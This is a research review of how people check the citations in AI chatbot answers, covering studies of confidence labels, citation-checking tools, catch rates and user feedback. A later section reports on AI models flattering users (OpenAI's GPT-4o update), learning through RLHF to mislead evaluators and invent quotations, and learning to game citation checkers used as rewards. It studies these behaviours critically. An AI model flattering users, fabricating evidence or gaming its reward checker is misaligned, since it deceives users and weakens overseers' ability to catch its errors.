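Tools meant to help people check information can also hinder them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 people search for the answer to a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third saw the same overview beside a chatbot that coached people in lateral reading and refused to answer the medical question.

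Of the participants who saw ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw the wrong overview and 52.2% of those who also had the coach. The nine-point gain from the coach could easily be due to chance. Only 42.4% of people with the coach opened any search result, compared with 64.2% of those with the overview alone and 85.2% of those with neither. People talked to the coach for about three minutes on average in a study designed to last seven, and nearly always did so before searching. One participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The coaching seems to have used up time and patience that people might otherwise have spent on the sources.

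### Labels for confidence and sources

A label showing a chatbot's confidence takes almost no time to read, but users may disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues, who ran the YouGov survey, showed possible designs to the eight chatbot users they interviewed, all Americans aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. Some took a figure such as 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

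The researchers then tested labels on 5,151 US adults. Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, for at least 30 seconds. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label in one of three designs, source icons alone, source icons and a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or no label at all.

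Participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned these labels without regard to whether the answer was right, yet the labels affected ratings as much as correctness did. The label's design mattered little. Simple confidence labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages, but ratings often did not differ between labeled and unlabeled answers.

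Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust depended almost entirely on correctness and no longer differed between designs. This is unsurprising, since a label doesn't help someone who already knows the answer is wrong. Outside an experiment, users are seldom told whether an answer is correct, so participants' trust before they found out is the better guide to how labels would affect users.

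People rated the medical answers as less accurate and less trustworthy than the others, whatever the label. They weren't noticeably better at picking out the wrong medical answers, though the lower ratings could reflect healthy caution. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was not significantly different for medicine, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Their average rating for medical answers was still 3.6 out of 5.

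Participants saw a picture of a conversation and couldn't open any sources, so the experiment tests what impression the labels make, not whether they help people check sources. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, during the research, and one has since moved to OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in how labels affect trust, but it is hard to see how such small effects would benefit either.

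### Doubt without action

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, a tool that gives readers more specific reasons for doubt. It splits an AI answer and the research papers behind it into single claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards, so the tool also helps readers check whether the answer is complete, but only against the papers it has been given.

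Twenty-six researchers at NASA, the US space agency, each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words. One compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. They used PaperTrail for one text and a more ordinary interface for the other, in which clicking a sentence displayed the source passage. Trust in the AI was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the AI's wording survived, ignoring minor words:

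reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ number of words in the longer version)

Reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail. People trusted the AI less but left its text much as it was.

Lack of time explains some of this. Participants had about twenty minutes per text, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question they typed themselves. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." They also found PaperTrail harder to use. More basically, doubting a claim doesn't tell a writer how to correct it. Somebody who sees that a claim has no match must still read the paper, work out what it does support and rewrite the text. The participants were unpaid volunteers working on a subject they had not chosen, so they had little reason to do that work.

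The gap may be smaller when acting on doubt means doing less, as it does for the woman with the sore knee, who can decide not to buy the corvane. It is probably larger for someone who needs an answer and would have to find a better one.

The measure of reliance is also crude. Correcting the size of a Mars crew might mean changing a single word, which would hardly affect the score, and the researchers did not count how many errors people fixed. With only 26 participants after 12 exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in editing.

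### How automatic citation checkers work

PaperTrail leaves the final judgement to the reader, while an automatic citation checker gives a verdict. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, describe a typical design, built for scientists who review each other's papers. Even these experts check citations selectively and treat the task as a low priority, according to interviews by Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*. RefVerifier works in four steps:

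1. It finds each citation and works out which claim the citation is meant to support. A sentence stating that corvane reduces knee pain and is safe with blood thinners contains two claims.
2. It looks up the reference in databases of publications and tries to download a free copy of the full text.
3. It searches the text for the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. An AI model compares the passages with the claim. The verdict is "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information", with a short explanation.

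A mistake at any step can make the software's verdict wrong. RefVerifier obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science but 35% in biomedicine, where an ordinary user may have the most at stake. The tool found the right passage 98% of the time when the evidence was in an article's summary, but 68% of the time when it had to search a whole paper.

RefVerifier's verdict matched a human's on 71% of 145 citations from eight real manuscripts. This is a rough estimate, since only one person judged the citations. Most of the claims were also well supported, so even a program that always answered "supported" would have scored well.

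Most of the wrong verdicts were too cautious. In 25 cases, the tool rated a claim "partially supported" when the human rated it "supported". Reviewers who tried it complained that small differences in terminology could cause this. The tool made a worse error with some paywalled articles. It retrieved only the free first pages, didn't find the evidence there and returned "not supported" instead of warning that it couldn't read the rest. A user would take this verdict for a fault in the answer.

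### False alarms

Other checkers also reject many good citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a study from the consulting firm PwC, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 624 citations in one long document. They had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series (a tool from calculus) as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the most obvious, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive models were not reliably better than the cheapest.

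How much these false alarms matter depends on how many of the assistant's citations are unsupported. Suppose a checker rejects 90% of unsupported citations and 30% of good ones, which is in line with these results. The table applies this checker to two assistants, one with 30 unsupported citations in every 100, about the average in CiteTrace, and one with 12, like Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Per 100 citations | 30 are bad | 12 are bad |
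|---|---|---|
| Bad citations flagged | 27 | 11 |
| Good citations flagged | 21 | 26 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 44% | 71% |
| Share of approved citations that are bad | 6% | 2% |

The checker's approval would be useful in both cases, but its warnings would be much less useful, especially for the better assistant. Users who found that most warnings were false would probably start to ignore them. Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

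Results from law are no better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right. Misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accept citations that name the right case but the wrong page. In *GANDR* (2026), an AI checker and legally trained people chose the same verdict out of four only 45.8% of the time, although they often agreed that a claim lacked full support.

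Software struggles even to check whether a source exists when the citation has no link. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automatic database lookups agreed with human judgements on only 46% of a sample, partly because a reference missing from the databases may still be real. Chatbots also perform poorly. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 AI models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

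Some of these weaknesses should shrink as models improve. On one set of 100 claims, when the researchers supplied the right passages, RefVerifier's accuracy rose from 59% with the smallest model to 73% with the strongest. But the strongest model's accuracy fell to 64% when it used passages the tool had found itself, and a better model wouldn't give the tool access to articles it can't open.

### Whether a second AI restores oversight

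A user who accepts a checker's verdict without reading the source trusts the checker instead of the assistant. This can still be an improvement, because a checker can examine every citation, while most users open very few. Its task is also narrow enough that anyone with a set of citations known to be good or bad can count its mistakes. An organisation independent of the assistant's developer could do this and publish the results. The user would still have to trust that organisation and assume that the checker does as well on their question as it did in the test.

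The improvement is smaller if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists known weaknesses of AI judges, including a preference for their own output and inconsistent verdicts, and treats any single verdict as uncertain. Leung and colleagues also asked six models to label their document. When the six disagreed about whether a source supported a claim, individual models matched the human reviewer's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time. So a second AI's opinion is least reliable in doubtful cases, where a user would most want one.

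Developers can also use such checkers during training to reward a model for good citations, so users might see fewer errors without doing anything. But Leung and colleagues warn that the model will learn the checker's faults. They say it may learn to produce bad citations that pass a lenient checker, or to hedge or cite less if the checker is too strict. Users can't see which checker a developer used or how strict it was.

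Users are better able to judge a checker's verdict for themselves if it shows the passage behind that verdict. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught about twice as many wrong answers after reading passages from the source as after reading an AI's explanation. With the passage in view, a user can overrule a bad verdict in seconds. The 11 reviewers who tried RefVerifier strongly agreed that they would recheck a "not supported" verdict, and they tended to disagree that they would accept a "supported" one without review.

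Even an accurate verdict covers only whether the source supports the claim. In the corvane example, a checker might well detect the excluded patients but would miss the regulator's warning, because it searches only the sources the answer cites.

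## How many citation errors user checking would catch

Two measurements give a rough idea of how many wrong answers ordinary users would catch. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation for 9.77% of the answers that had one. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article recognised about 74% of the wrong answers. If users check wrong answers as often as right ones and then read that well, they catch about 7%:

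catch rate = opening rate × detection rate = 0.0977 × 0.74 ≈ 0.072

Pew Research Center recorded a click on a link in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits. If users open cited sources at that rate, they catch about 0.7% of citation errors.

These inputs come from different tasks and count different things. Ding and colleagues counted mouse hovers as checks, so their 7% is a high estimate of how often users check. Irons and colleagues gave participants the article and excluded any that a participant finished in under 30 seconds. The results are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates. Users probably catch at most one wrong answer in ten, and perhaps one in a hundred or fewer.

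Kim and colleagues used hard yes-or-no questions to measure how often the same people opened sources and how often they recognised errors. Their participants opened sources more often than Ding and colleagues' did but recognised errors less often, and multiplying the two rates gives a similar result in both studies.

| Assumption | Sources opened | Errors recognised | Caught per 1,000 wrong answers |
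|---|---|---|---|
| Google users' clicks, short plain articles | 1% | 74% | 7 |
| Hovering in an experiment, short plain articles | 9.77% | 74% | 72 |
| Hard yes-or-no questions, both rates measured together | 25.0% | 37.0% | 93 |
| Hovering in an experiment, perfect readers | 9.77% | 100% | 98 |
| Everyone looks every time, short plain articles | 100% | 74% | 740 |

How often users open cited sources matters most because it has far more room to rise. If users opened every source, the catch rate would rise from 7% to 74%, whereas perfect reading at the current opening rate would raise it to only 10%. Better reading skills and clearer passages therefore help little when users rarely open the sources.

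The estimate also treats each answer as a single claim with a single source. If a user looks at 9.77% of Claude Sonnet's answers in Seo and colleagues' CiteTrace data but opens only one of the average 12.7 citations in each, the catch rate for unsupported claims drops to about 0.6%. For Claude Haiku, which averages 5.3 citations per answer, it is about 1.4%. The same problem applies to Google's summaries, 88% of which cited at least three sources in Pew's data. These figures cover only checks of whether a source supports a claim, so the catch rate for all kinds of error is lower still.

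Users could catch many more errors if they aimed their checks at wrong answers. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and users still check only 9.77% of all answers. To catch half of the wrong answers, they would have to check 68% of them and about 3% of the right ones, making them twenty times as likely to check an answer when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues' participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Aiming checks at important questions is more realistic, because people know what matters to them before they know whether the answer is right.

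### How much a careful user would have to check

A user might also check a random sample of citations to find out how far to trust an assistant. If a share q of its citations is faulty, the chance of meeting at least one faulty citation in n checks is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

In CiteTrace, 30.6% of citations did not support the answer. At that rate, a user who checks nine citations at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is faulty. Xu and colleagues found that close to one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported. If one citation in nine is faulty, the user must check 26 to have the same chance. Both figures assume that the user recognises every faulty citation. If the user recognises only 74% of them, the figures rise to 12 and 35.

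Irons and colleagues measured 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article. At that rate, nine checks take about 7 minutes, 26 take about 20 minutes and 35 take about 27 minutes.

Real checks take longer, because each citation may lead to a new page. Irons and colleagues also timed only the judgements that people got right.

A user who finds a bad citation learns only that the assistant makes mistakes, which the company already warns about. A sample with no errors is more informative, but it must be large to show that errors are rare. After n checks without an error, the user can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 error-free checks, or nearly four hours at the laboratory pace, and the result may not hold after the next update to the model. A good record also doesn't show that the particular claim the user wants to rely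 on is correct.

Checking that claim once can be well worth the effort. Irons and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, which puts the cost of a 46-second check at about 15 cents. Suppose an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and the user would recognise 74% of errors. The check is then worth making if a mistake would cost more than about $2.30. By this reckoning, it makes sense to skip the check for a film's release date but not for a blood thinner, so a low rate of opening sources across all questions is partly sensible.

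### Whether a few readers can protect the rest

When many people read the same page, each of them can check rarely and somebody will still notice an error. If each of N readers independently has a chance p of noticing, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each reader has a 0.7% chance of noticing a citation error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of a thousand readers will notice it.

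Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English edition used its references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views and hovered over a footnote long enough to see the reference on 1.4%. Both rates are lower than the corresponding rates for AI answers in Pew's data and Ding and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, since Ding and colleagues paid their participants, but it gives no reason to think that Wikipedia depends on unusually diligent readers.

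At a rate of 0.29% of page views, about a thousand views give a 95% chance that somebody clicks at least one reference on the page. But a page can have dozens of references, and about 83% of the articles that people viewed had fewer than roughly 300 views in the month. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, gives figures of more than 35 million reference links and 14 million clicks in a month. 93% of the distinct addresses that Wikipedia cited received no click, whereas clicks spread at random would have reached about a third of the links.

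Many people who clicked a reference weren't checking a claim, either. People clicked references more often on short articles than on long ones (0.68% of views compared with 0.27%), and more often when the reference was about births, deaths or marriages. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that readers mostly turn to the references when the article doesn't contain what they want.

Wikipedia's editors probably do more of the checking, but the researchers deliberately excluded them from the data. An editor who finds a bad reference can also correct the page for every later reader.

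An AI answer written for one person has only one reader to check it, so N is 1. The same error may appear in thousands of people's answers, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice it, but that person cannot correct the others' answers.

The formula also assumes that every reader has some chance of noticing each error. If a reader has a 10% chance of noticing each error in one half, and the other half require knowledge that no reader has, the average chance is 5%, but even a million readers will find at most half of the errors. For most lay readers, the second half may include errors where the answer claims a cause but the source reports an association.

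### What happens to error reports

The company may never learn of even a widespread error. If a false claim reaches 1,000 people, 7.2% of them notice, and 1% of those who notice report it, the chance that the company gets at least one report is about 51%. If only 0.74% notice, the chance falls to 7%. The 1% reporting rate is a guess.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user feedback helped the company catch a problem within days. On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from early usage data and user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

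Every user could complain about flattery because it is visible in the answer itself, but only people who open a cited source can complain that it doesn't support the claim. A thumbs-down also carries little information. OpenAI writes that it "usually means something went wrong", but the company still has to find out what.

In the same episode, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In the same way, thousands of good ratings from users who never opened the sources could outweigh a few accurate complaints about them.

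### When user approval trains the model

Approval can do more harm when developers use it for training. The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI thinks this probably added to the flattery. In the general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. If users catch 7% of bad citations, the other 93% can earn the same approval as good ones. Training then only weakly favours good citations, and anything else that users like can outweigh this effect.

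Voters in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Miroyan and colleagues also found that voters slightly favoured answers citing social media and community platforms, and slightly disfavoured answers citing Wikipedia. Some of this may be reasonable, since a long encyclopedia article is a poor source for yesterday's match. But a model trained on such votes could learn to cite more social media on medical questions, where it is usually a bad source.

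Replacing the voters with AI judges doesn't solve the problem if the judges can't see the sources. Hou and colleagues had four AI models judge pairs of scientific answers that researchers had also compared, but without access to the cited papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. An assistant could win more often with such judges by naming more papers, whether or not it had used them.

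Developers can also train models directly on people's citation preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes collecting these preferences for 6,000 sentences and training models to follow them. This may help an assistant add citations where readers want them, but readers can want a citation without knowing whether the one supplied supports the sentence.

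In the best-known experiment on approval training, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win predicted human approval and then hired people to judge the results. The models were much smaller than today's. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

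Training with a reward model based on votes from a public chatbot comparison site hardly changed how often the model was right, but evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. The detection rate fell from 53% to 30%, which would cut the catch rate by over 40% even if people opened just as many sources. With a reward model built for this task, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points, and in a programming task it rose by 18.3.

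The trained model had become better at making up evidence. In one argument, it invented quotations with figures on the economic benefits of free access to research. An evaluator agreed with the argument because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluators could check the passage but had little time to search it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious flaws in this experiment. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received so little of the passage that it couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 87% of cases. It could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. They repeated the training with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the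 full passage for both models, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It also makes the experiment more relevant to citations, because a reward model that is never given the passage is much like a user who rates an answer without opening its sources. Both can reward only how convincing the evidence looks. An assistant with web search has access to the pages, so it has a better chance of being right than the model in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model trained on true correctness instead of predicted approval misled evaluators far less often.

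Newer research also suggests that preference training is blamed too much for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models at each stage of their training. Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, which raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one test, a simulated user disputes a correct answer with increasingly forceful replies, the last of which offers a citation. Two of the three models gave in less often after preference training.

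The study used small models trained on published datasets, so its results don't show what happens when a company trains on live ratings from its users. Agreeing with a user is also a different fault from citing a page that doesn't support the claim. But the study is a good reason not to assume that removing approval from training would fix either fault.

### Rare checks with serious consequences

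A low catch rate might be enough if getting caught were expensive. Ticket inspectors check few passengers, but a large fine still makes it sensible to buy a ticket. By the same logic, a developer has a financial reason to prevent an error if:

catch rate × share of caught errors that users report × penalty > cost of preventing the error

If users catch 7% of errors and report every one they catch, the penalty for a reported error has to be about 14 times the cost of preventing it to make prevention worthwhile. If they catch 0.7%, the penalty has to be about 135 times the cost. If they report only one in a hundred of the errors they catch, both penalties have to be a hundred times larger. A thumbs-down isn't that costly, but a bad review in a major newspaper or a lost contract might be.

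Developers can themselves attach consequences to errors. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that it had used tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. Under such a rule, a few confirmed reports could have a large effect.

The closest experimental support for this view comes from Chandna and colleagues, who found that training improved the model once the reward model had access to the passage. But the reward model scored answers throughout training, so the result is evidence that informed checks help, but it doesn't show whether rare checks would be enough.

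Rare checks are much better for measuring an assistant's error rate than for catching individual errors. Checking a thousand randomly chosen citations is enough to estimate the faulty share to within about three percentage points. At the laboratory pace, this would take one person about 13 hours, and a consumer group could publish the result. User reports can't replace such an audit, because people rarely report citations that turned out to be fine, so nobody knows how many they checked. A button for confirming that a source supports the claim would supply some of the missing data, but the sample still wouldn't be random, because users would choose which citations to check.
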